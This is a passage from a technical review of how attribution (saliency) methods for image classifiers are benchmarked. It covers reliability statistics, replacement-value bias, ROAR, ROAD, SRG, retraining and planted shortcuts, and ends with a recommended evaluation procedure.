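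Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula by collecting 13 human ratings of how similar the words were in each of 353 pairs, then repeating the collection. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 for single ratings. For averages of 13 ratings it was 0.940, and the formula gives 0.946. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both values, because the alpha for single ratings describes the rating process and the alpha for averages describes the data that people go on to use.

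Even when overall reliability is high, some pairs of methods can end up in the wrong order. Suppose four methods have true average ranks of 2.0, 2.4, 2.5 and 3.1, which would give an alpha of about 0.12. With 100 images, the gap between two average ranks has a standard error of about 0.17. The first method would beat the second in about 99% of test sets of this size, but the second and third would swap places in more than a quarter of them. With 10,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.017, and the second and third would almost never swap.

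### Why more images do not remove bias

Averaging does not remove an error that always favours the same method. Suppose that higher scores are better and method A truly scores 0.02 higher than method B on average, but the replacement value gives B an advantage of 0.05. The measured gap then averages 0.03 in B's favour. If the gap on single images has a standard deviation of 0.3, larger test sets are more likely to rank B first by mistake. This happens in 69% of test sets of 25 images, 84% of test sets of 100 images, and practically all test sets of 10,000.

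The 2020 test shows that high reliability proves little about the third claim. The two versions of MoRF, mean replacement and random colours, both gave rankings with a Spearman-Brown reliability of at least 0.999, but they ranked different methods first. Each result would very probably recur on another 10,000 images of the same kind, and the two would still contradict each other. Picard and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in a linear model, where there is no sampling noise.

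Localisation metrics have the same weakness. In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) compared saliency maps from four attribution methods with four kinds of reference for the same object: its full region, its outline, a box and a point. They used "soft" metrics, which use every pixel's score, and "hard" versions, most of which first keep only the map's top-scoring pixels. For each attribution method, they ranked the references by how well the maps matched them.

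The results stayed consistent across 1,000 random resamplings of the images, but switching from soft to hard metrics changed the rankings. Kendall's tau between the two sets of rankings was 0.67 on drawings of simple shapes, 0.42 on both three-dimensional shapes and brain tumour images, and −0.17 on chest CT scans. On the CT scans, the best-matching reference changed for three of the four methods. These rankings are of references, not attribution methods, but they show that a result can stay consistent across repeated samples of images and still depend on the implementation.

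*A standard for test reliability in group research* allows for a gain in reliability from extra raters only if more raters of the same kind could, at least in theory, be found. A researcher who has trained two students to judge children's aggressiveness could train more, but one who relies on a child's parents as raters can't add more parents. Photographs are like the students, since someone can always take more. But a test that replaces every removed pixel with black has sampled only one replacement value, whether it uses 100 images or 10,000.

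### Comparing two methods on the same images

To check the first claim for a particular pair of methods, an evaluator can subtract one method's score from the other's on each image, since both were scored on the same images. Both methods often score well on an easy image, and the subtraction removes what the two scores share.

This can save a lot of computation. If two methods' scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, their difference has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.5, near the low end of the averages for MoRF in the 2020 test, this is half the variance for uncorrelated scores, so half as many images give the same precision.

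Gevaert and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works on these differences and does not require them to follow a bell curve. In the following invented example, two methods have been scored on six images, and a positive difference means that A did better:

| Image | Score of A minus score of B | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | 6 |
| 2 | +0.12 | 5 |
| 3 | +0.08 | 4 |
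| 4 | −0.05 | 3 |
| 5 | +0.02 | 2 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 1 |

The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks for each method. A's wins add up to 17 and B's to 4. If neither method had an advantage, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 64 combinations of signs would be equally likely. The totals are at least as uneven as 17 to 4 in 14 of them, so the p-value is 14/64, or 0.22. Six images are too few to show that A is better, although it won on four of them.

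With a small p-value, a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be too small to matter. With 10,000 images, a method that wins on only 52% of them is four standard errors above an even split. Gevaert and colleagues therefore also report the share of images on which one method beats the other, which they call the "common language effect size". For two methods, alpha expresses this share less directly.

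The win share doesn't measure the size of the wins, so a method can have the higher win share and the worse average. In the earlier example with concentration scores, one method did better on nine of the ten images but had the worse average because of a single very bad score. A comparison should report both the average and the win share.

### DeepSHAP against DeepLIFT

Gevaert and colleagues used this approach to decide whether DeepSHAP is worth the extra computation. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over many reference images, so it needs much more computation than a single DeepLIFT map. The two methods had looked very similar when the researchers compared each with a random map. The direct comparison between them used 256 images from each dataset and counted only differences with a p-value below 0.01.

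On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on about 60% to 80% of images under most metrics. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were much closer. On MNIST, DeepLIFT won on a majority of images under almost all metrics.

The ImageNet result supports the first claim and undermines the second. If DeepSHAP truly wins on 60% of images, it will win on most of the images in more than 99.9% of random sets of 256. But someone who chooses it for a single photograph will still have a 40% chance of getting the worse-scoring map.

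The MNIST result shows why the first claim needs the words "from the same source". DeepSHAP's lead on ImageNet is more than luck, but it is little evidence of how the method would rank on handwritten digits. The two tests used different networks as well as different images, so the comparison does not show whether the networks or the images caused the reversal.

Even within one dataset, which method has the higher average score can depend on the mix of images. Suppose method A scores 0.10 higher than method B on frogs and 0.05 lower on trucks. With equal numbers of frogs and trucks, A is ahead by 0.025. If only a fifth of the images are frogs, B is ahead by 0.02. Both averages are correct, and averaging over more images from one mix would not give the result for the other.

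Gevaert and colleagues also compared DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Grad-CAM did better on most of the metrics they had kept, but DeepSHAP clearly won on two: IROF, which removes whole segments, and the number of pixels that must be deleted before the predicted class changes. A method's win share therefore depends on the metric as well as the dataset. They note that a developer with limited computing power might reasonably choose Grad-CAM, which needs much less computation.

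### How many images does it take to find the same winner?

Gomez and Mouchère ask how small a test set can be without changing the winner, which they define as the method that ranks first most often. They look for the smallest number of images, $N'$, for which a random selection would give the same winner as the full set at least 95% of the time.

For the calculation, they treat each image as an independent draw in which method $i$ ranks first with probability $p_i$, the share of first places it had in the full test set. The probability of any particular set of counts $n'_1,\dots,n'_M$ for $M$ methods is then

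$$\frac{N'!}{n'_1!\cdots n'_M!}\,p_1^{n'_1}\cdots p_M^{n'_M}.$$

The chance that the original winner stays on top is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes in which it has more first places than any other method. The number of outcomes grows so fast that the calculation covered only a sample of them.

If one of two methods ranks first on 80% of images, 7 images are enough. At 60% it takes about 65, and at 55% about 270. The number needed depends on the best method's lead over the next-best method, and therefore heavily on which methods are compared.

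The results for normally trained ResNet-50 networks show this dependence. They are averages over five datasets and eight metrics, and each test set had 100 to 200 images.

| Methods compared | Share of the test set needed |
|---|---|
| Four that propagate information back to the pixels, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | 25.8% |
| Four relatives of CAM, including Grad-CAM | 47.3% |
| Four that alter the image, including occlusion and RISE | 70.0% |
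| Score-CAM, RISE and SmoothGrad | 81.1% |

In one of these comparisons, which used the deletion metric on bird photographs, RISE came first on about 60% of images among the four methods that alter the image. Its closest rival came first on at most 40%, so no more than about 65 of the 200 photographs (33%) would be needed. The average for that group of methods is 70%, so the leading methods must have been much closer together under some of the other metrics or datasets.

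These figures don't fit well with Gomez and Mouchère's statement that inconsistent rankings make benchmarking nearly impossible. Rankings varied from image to image, but on average a fraction of a small test set was enough to reproduce the winner.

But the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the observed shares of first places are the true ones. If two methods are equally good, a set of 100 images will still split 55 to 45 or more unevenly 37% of the time. The calculation then treats the method that won by chance as the better one. Its answer also cannot exceed 100% of the test set, even when a close comparison needs 270 images and only 100 are available. It therefore measures how easily a smaller sample reproduces the result of this test set, and a new test set could have a different winner.

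Such small tests are hard to justify when the metric takes little compute. Using fewer images matters more for methods that take a lot of compute, such as RISE. A sensible approach is to run a pilot study, use Gomez and Mouchère's calculation to work out how many images are needed to tell the closest pair of methods apart, and then collect that many new ones. They also tried changing how the network is trained, which often made the rankings more consistent.

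### Choosing a default method and relying on one map

A researcher choosing a default method for a software package mainly needs to know which method scores highest on average. Low alpha is not a reason to reject the ranking if the test set is large and the gap between the leading methods is several times its standard error. In that case, the winner would probably win again under the same metric and settings, on similar images and the same network. Before recommending it for X-rays or another network, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison on those images or that network. It is also worth trying a different replacement value before calling the winner better in general.

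A doctor looking at the saliency map for one scan needs to know whether that map is right, but the average ranking gives only a weak reason to prefer one method's map over another's. With two methods and an alpha of 0.13, the method that scores better on most scans still scores worse on almost one in three. Ranking first also doesn't mean that a method's map is good, since even the best average $F$ in the 2020 test was close to zero.

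The doctor could instead score several maps of the scan itself and use the best-scoring one. Whether this helps depends on why the rankings vary. Suppose A is the better method on every scan, but noise in the metric puts B first on 32% of them. Choosing by the metric on each scan would then give the doctor the worse map 32% of the time, while always using A would never do so. Now suppose the metric is always right and B is better on 32% of scans. Choosing by the metric would then give the better map every time, while always using A would give the worse map on 32% of scans. Alpha is 0.13 in both cases, so the doctor can't use it to choose between the two policies.

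An auditor checking whether a hospital picked a reasonable attribution method can compare the methods' average scores, and how often each one scores best, over a large sample of the hospital's scans. But if the audit concerns a single disputed diagnosis, the auditor, like a doctor reading one scan, needs evidence about that scan, such as whether covering the highlighted area in several different ways changes the classifier's prediction.

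## What makes a comparison of attribution methods more trustworthy?

Averaging over more images reduces noise in a metric's scores but not the bias that comes from how the metric is implemented. Researchers have tried to reduce that bias by changing the altered images, the network, or how they determine the correct answer, but most of these remedies solve one problem and create another.

### Retraining after removal

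A network may respond arbitrarily to images with missing pixels because it wasn't trained on any. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains new networks on such images. The evaluator computes saliency maps for all the training and test images and replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the dataset mean. The evaluator then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in the saliency method's favor because it suggests that the top-ranked pixels were ones a network needs.

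Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random maps on this test, and that only certain methods that combine many noisy gradients did better.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because the retrained network can use different parts of the picture from the original network. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a correct map marks the snow, so the evaluator greys it out. The new network then learns to recognise ears and fur instead, its accuracy stays high, and the correct map gets a bad score. ROAR measures whether a map finds information that any network would need, so a poor result doesn't show that a method's maps were wrong about the original network.

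The shape of the removed area can also reveal what the object is. If a map marks a bird exactly, greying out those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise it. A precise map could then score worse than a vague one.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Comparing five methods at five levels of removal takes 25 training runs. Because ROAR cannot score individual maps, it can't be used to calculate how consistent the ranking is across images.

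### ROAD: filling holes from their surroundings

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) traced many of the conflicts between removal tests to information in the shape of the removed regions. It introduced ROAD ("remove and debias"), which makes these regions harder to detect and requires no retraining, saving up to 99% of the computation.

The evaluator sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Some of the neighbours may be missing too, so the evaluator solves for all the missing values together. For example, if a row of four pixels has the values 10, missing, missing and 40, the missing values become 20 and 30, each the average of the pixels beside it. The evaluator also adds a little noise, because a perfectly smooth patch would be easy to recognise.

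The drawback is that a good reconstruction removes little information. A single missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so ROAD almost restores it, whereas a large hole becomes a smooth patch without detail. A map with scattered high scores therefore tends to do badly even if those pixels matter. This probably explains why SmoothGrad came last of eight methods under ROAD in Vandersmissen and Oramas's comparison, but third after they blurred its maps.

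### SRG: subtracting one removal order from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found that the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. They proposed the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG, which is the area under the output curve when the least relevant pixels go first minus the area when the most relevant go first. With the same replacement value in both, this is

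$$\mathrm{SRG}=\text{Insertion}-\text{Deletion},$$

and high is good.

The subtraction cancels anything that raises or lowers both curves equally, such as a high starting output. It also gives the score a natural zero. The reverse of a random order is also random, so a random map has an expected SRG of 0.

However, the subtraction does not remove the effect of the replacement value. In the earlier example of a model with output $x_1+2x_2$ and a picture with $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, the winner still depends on it:

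| Replacement values | SRG, gradient times input | SRG, gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2.5 and 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Picard and colleagues tested SRG on ResNet-50 with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement values, and the ranking still changed with the replacement value. They think the ranking looked stable in the original tests because those used replacement values that remove little information. It is unclear how unstable SRG is. In their appendix, they call it just as unstable as deletion and insertion, but in the main text they say only that it doesn't entirely solve the problem. The claim in the appendix is also hard to reconcile with their finding that insertion rankings were fairly stable.

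### A blank image for each network

Picard and colleagues reasoned that an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty to a network. Their own solution was to search for an image that brings all the features entering the classifier's last layer as close to zero as possible. That layer turns the features, $h$, into the class logits, $Wh+b$, so if every feature is zero, only the constants $b$ are left and the image contributes nothing.

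An unrestricted search could end in an image unlike any photograph. To avoid this, they treated the image as a sum of waves, fixed the strength of each wave at its average in the dataset, and let the search change only the waves' positions, or phases $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\left\|h\!\left(\mathcal F^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})\right)\right\|^2.$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed strengths and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The evaluator uses this image to replace the removed pixels.

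These images differed greatly across nine networks trained on ImageNet. As replacement values, they offered a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data than the usual values did. Each image is also independent of the photograph under test, so it can't put back the evidence that the evaluator removed, as generative models can.

Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible image. Also, only the complete replacement image gives features near zero. Halfway through deletion, the network's input is a patchwork of the photograph and the replacement image, and the network may respond to the seams. The two properties that Picard and colleagues measured also don't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

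### Training the network to handle missing pixels

Gomez and Mouchère changed the network instead of the replacement value. Unlike ROAR, which needs a new network for every method and removal level, their approach needs only one, on which the evaluator then runs the ordinary metrics. They tried three changes to the training of ResNet-50:

- **Altered images.** Alongside each batch of normal pictures, the network also learns from copies with some areas darkened, blacked out or blurred, as in the metrics.
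- **Adversarial images.** The network also learns from pictures with tiny changes designed to mislead it, which should make its output vary more smoothly.
- **Focal loss.** The usual training penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Focal loss multiplies this by $(1-p)^\gamma$, which reduces the pressure to become ever more confident about easy pictures. With $\gamma=2$ and $p=0.9$, the penalty is only a hundredth of the usual one.

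The table shows the average change in Krippendorff's alpha over five datasets and eight metrics.

| Change to training | All 12 attribution methods | Four methods that alter the image |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | +0.061 | +0.090 |
| Adversarial images | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Focal loss | +0.032 | +0.019 |
| Altered images and focal loss | +0.067 | +0.111 |
| All three | +0.083 | +0.064 |

These average gains are small, and the effect varies widely between metrics. On photographs of cars, combining altered images with focal loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that hides the highlighted area. But alpha fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for a metric that hides everything except that area, and from 0.53 to 0.42 for one that unblurs one patch at a time.

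The training helped the networks recognise altered pictures. With altered images and focal loss, accuracy on such pictures rose by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset. But accuracy on normal pictures fell in 28 of the 35 combinations of training setting and dataset. With all three changes, it fell on every dataset, by 1.8 to 6.6 points.

A higher alpha did not always make the winner easier to identify. For the four methods that alter the image, altered images and focal loss raised alpha by 0.111, yet the share of the test set needed to reproduce the winner rose from 70.0% to 75.6%. For four relatives of CAM, alpha rose by only 0.016, but the share fell from 47.3% to 28.5%. Alpha can rise because the worst method ranks last more consistently across images, even if the scores of the best two methods have moved closer together.

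A ranking obtained on the retrained network may not apply to the original. If a hospital plans to use the retrained network, the comparison tests the right one, although retraining loses some accuracy. If it keeps the original, the ranking describes a related network that may rely on different features. Gomez and Mouchère measured how consistent the rankings became, not whether they were right for the original. In the pointing-game study by Nishankar and colleagues, rankings from different networks agreed poorly. Those networks had different designs, so two ResNet-50s may agree better, but an evaluator should check this.

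The evaluator could rank the methods on both the original network and the retrained one. If the rankings match, the retrained network is at least a plausible substitute for the original. If they differ, the cause could be a real difference between the networks or the original network's arbitrary responses to altered pictures.

The retraining may also favour some attribution methods. Gomez and Mouchère chose which areas to alter by averaging the network's last feature maps, which gives a coarse grid like the one CAM uses. The network may therefore have learned to handle large, compact altered areas better than scattered ones.

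In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) also fine-tuned networks on pictures with missing patches, but deleted only one patch at a time during testing. This keeps the test pictures close to the training data, but it cannot detect redundant evidence, such as the dog's two ears in the earlier example.

### Pictures with a known answer

Some benchmarks avoid the need for a good replacement value for removed pixels by controlling what is in the image. FunnyBirds (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) consists of computer-generated birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The evaluator can generate the same bird without its wings and compare the change in the network's output with the wings' scores in the saliency map.

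Another approach is to plant a shortcut in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text in which researchers insert a word that gives away the answer, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether attribution methods rank it near the top. The verification is essential because a model may not use the word even when it would help.

*Learn to Rank* includes a similar experiment with pictures. The researchers added a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and fine-tuned a vision transformer on the result. The fine-tuned transformer correctly classified all sunglasses pictures with a circle. Their attribution method, AHA, draws its maps with a second network, which they had trained to explain the original transformer. Its first maps for the fine-tuned transformer highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The circle became prominent only after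 they had adjusted the second network on the picture for up to five steps, using the fine-tuned transformer's responses.

Such tests are better at identifying bad maps than at ranking good methods. If a network clearly relies on a circle and a map misses it, the map is wrong. But a method that finds circles may still be poor at explaining predictions on ordinary photographs, where the evidence can be spread out, redundant or low in contrast.

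FunnyBirds may be a poor guide to how methods rank on ordinary photographs, even though its answers are more certain. In a test with pasted patterns by Gevaert and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP were clearly the best at finding the pattern, but they did worse on several other metrics. Both produced coarse maps, which suit a single compact pattern. Rankings can also reverse between simple and natural pictures, as they did for DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT on MNIST and ImageNet.

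### Current practice

Recent papers often use more than one replacement value, but they handle the results differently. *Learn to Rank* averages every score in its main tables over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacement images, and gives the separate results in a supplement. Averaging makes the scores depend less on any one replacement value, but it can hide a change in ranking. In the two-pixel example, the deletion scores average 3.19 for gradient times input and 3.06 for the gradient method. Lower scores are better, so the gradient method wins on average, but only the separate scores show that it loses with one of the two replacement values.

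Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, reported such a reversal openly. They paired each of four network designs for finding defects in semiconductor wafer maps with an attribution method that suited it. With removed pixels set to zero, a small vision transformer explained by attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all its layers, had a deletion score of 0.211 (lower is better). The other three networks, explained by Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

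The order of the four pairs reversed when blur was used instead of zero, even though the original result was convincing by the usual statistical standards. The differences were more than 1.1 standard deviations, with each design trained three times and tested on about 200 wafer maps each time.

Jia and colleagues had a reason to prefer zero as the replacement value: in a wafer map, it already means there is no wafer at that point, so it is a natural way to represent missing evidence. The first result is therefore more relevant to wafer inspection than one based on an arbitrary default, but it still covers only one replacement value. They conclude that a ranking is specific to a particular combination of network, attribution method and way of removing pixels.

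They also ran RISE on all four networks as a control, and its deletion scores were about 0.1 on each. This suggests that the large gap came mostly from the attribution methods, not the networks. RISE also beat the method chosen for each network, which comparing only the four original pairs would not have shown.

Random maps show whether a metric can distinguish a real map from one that contains no information. Random scores exposed the fault in the language-model metric that Huang and Chan examined.

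### Methods trained on the metric

Several recent attribution methods directly optimise the scores that researchers use to compare them. MDA, a 2025 method for vision transformers, searches for the best order of patches for each picture. AHA and Ra-NEM instead train a second network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores.

Training requires a score that changes smoothly, but sorting pixels does not allow this, because a small change in their scores either swaps two pixels or does nothing. AHA therefore uses a soft version of sorting, in which a pixel can be partly in one position and partly in another. Its training then adjusts the second network to minimise

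$$\text{Deletion}-\text{Insertion},$$

plus a penalty for isolated peaks in the map. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM by a similar route, choosing at random how many top-ranked pixels to keep each time.

Optimising insertion and deletion scores makes them weaker evidence of fidelity, even if they measure fidelity and optimising them is therefore sensible. Suppose 80% of accurate maps and 20% of inaccurate maps reach a good score. Reaching it makes a map's odds of being accurate four times higher. If training raises both figures to 95%, reaching the score is no longer evidence of accuracy. Training may not go that far in practice, but it searches for any map that scores well, including maps that exploit the classifier's odd responses to altered pictures.

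Training AHA on individual pixels could exploit fine patterns that target weaknesses of the classifier. To reduce this danger, AHA ranks square regions during training and keeps changing the size and position of the grid. These precautions make some forms of exploitation harder, but the need for them confirms that a map can score well without showing what matters to the classifier.

Other metrics provide a partial check. The table compares AHA and MDA with TIS and ViT-CX, two methods that were not trained on the scores, using the same 5,000 ImageNet images. ROAD here is the LeRF score minus the MoRF score, and MAS is a version of insertion minus deletion that also accounts for the size of the pixel scores. Higher is better in every column.

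| Attribution method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 | 0.174 |

AHA stays first under ROAD, so its success extends beyond the exact score it trained on. But its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA falls from second place to third. ROAD and MAS also work by removing pixels, so neither is a fully independent test.

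Another result from *Learn to Rank* shows how little a high score can reveal about a particular network. The paper tested maps from its second network trained to explain one vision transformer, ViT-B/32, on a related one, ViT-B/16. The maps scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, while MDA scored only 0.624, although it had optimised its maps for ViT-B/16 itself. The two transformers probably rely on many of the same features, so the borrowed maps may be largely right. But AHA made them from the picture and the class label without using ViT-B/16, so they could not reveal anything specific to that transformer, such as a reliance on white circles.

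AHA's optional adjustment addresses this by using the responses of the network being explained. It also improves the score on the same image that is then used for evaluation, so gains on the insertion and deletion metrics are expected.

A method trained on the metric can still produce maps that depend on the network it explains. Ra-NEM, for example, computes its maps from that network's internal features. When Møller and colleagues randomised the network's weights, the new maps had a rank correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones. This test does not show whether the maps describe the network correctly.

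### A procedure for comparing methods

Gevaert and colleagues recommend four steps: choose a control such as a random map, select metrics in a pilot study, test every method against the control, and compare the best few with each other. In the pilot, they keep metrics with a high alpha and drop those that largely duplicate each other.

This saves computation, but choosing by alpha can hide bias. In their ImageNet example, they kept the version of each metric with the highest alpha. In the 2020 test, the same rule would have kept MoRF with the dataset mean and discarded MoRF with random colours, so the evaluator would not have seen that the two versions ranked different methods first.

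In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution results, which they say is not an agreed standard. It covers the network and its output, what counts as a feature, the reference picture, the method's settings and sources of randomness, and any known weaknesses. It also includes a sanity check, at least one fidelity metric and at least one measure of stability. A study can follow the checklist and still leave out settings that change which method scores best. One of the checklist's sample answers gives an insertion score of 0.74 but omits the replacement value and the number of steps.

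The following procedure combines these recommendations with the checks that Tomsett and colleagues ran:

1. Before scoring anything, write down what the comparison is for, which network and output it concerns, and which attribution methods and settings it includes. Choose a main metric and replacement value that suit the purpose, and give the reason.
2. Use separate pilot images to estimate how many test images the closest comparison needs. Include a random map and an edge detector. If the metric ranks either above real methods, find out why before using it.
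3. Score every method on the same test images. Repeat any random steps often enough that the noise is small compared with the gaps between methods.
4. Repeat the comparison with at least one replacement value that removes a lot of information and one that keeps the picture more natural. Also vary the removal order, the number of steps and the stopping point, one at a time.
5. Add a test of a different kind, such as a planted shortcut that the network demonstrably uses. This matters most if any of the methods trained on the main metric.
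6. Report the results for each setting separately, with the average score, the spread between images, the share of images on which each leading method beats the other, and alpha for the exact list of methods. State which methods trained on which metrics, and publish the scores for individual images.

If the winner changes in step 4, the evaluator should name a winner only for the settings that suit the purpose chosen in step 1. If no setting suits that purpose better than the others, the comparison has no overall winner.
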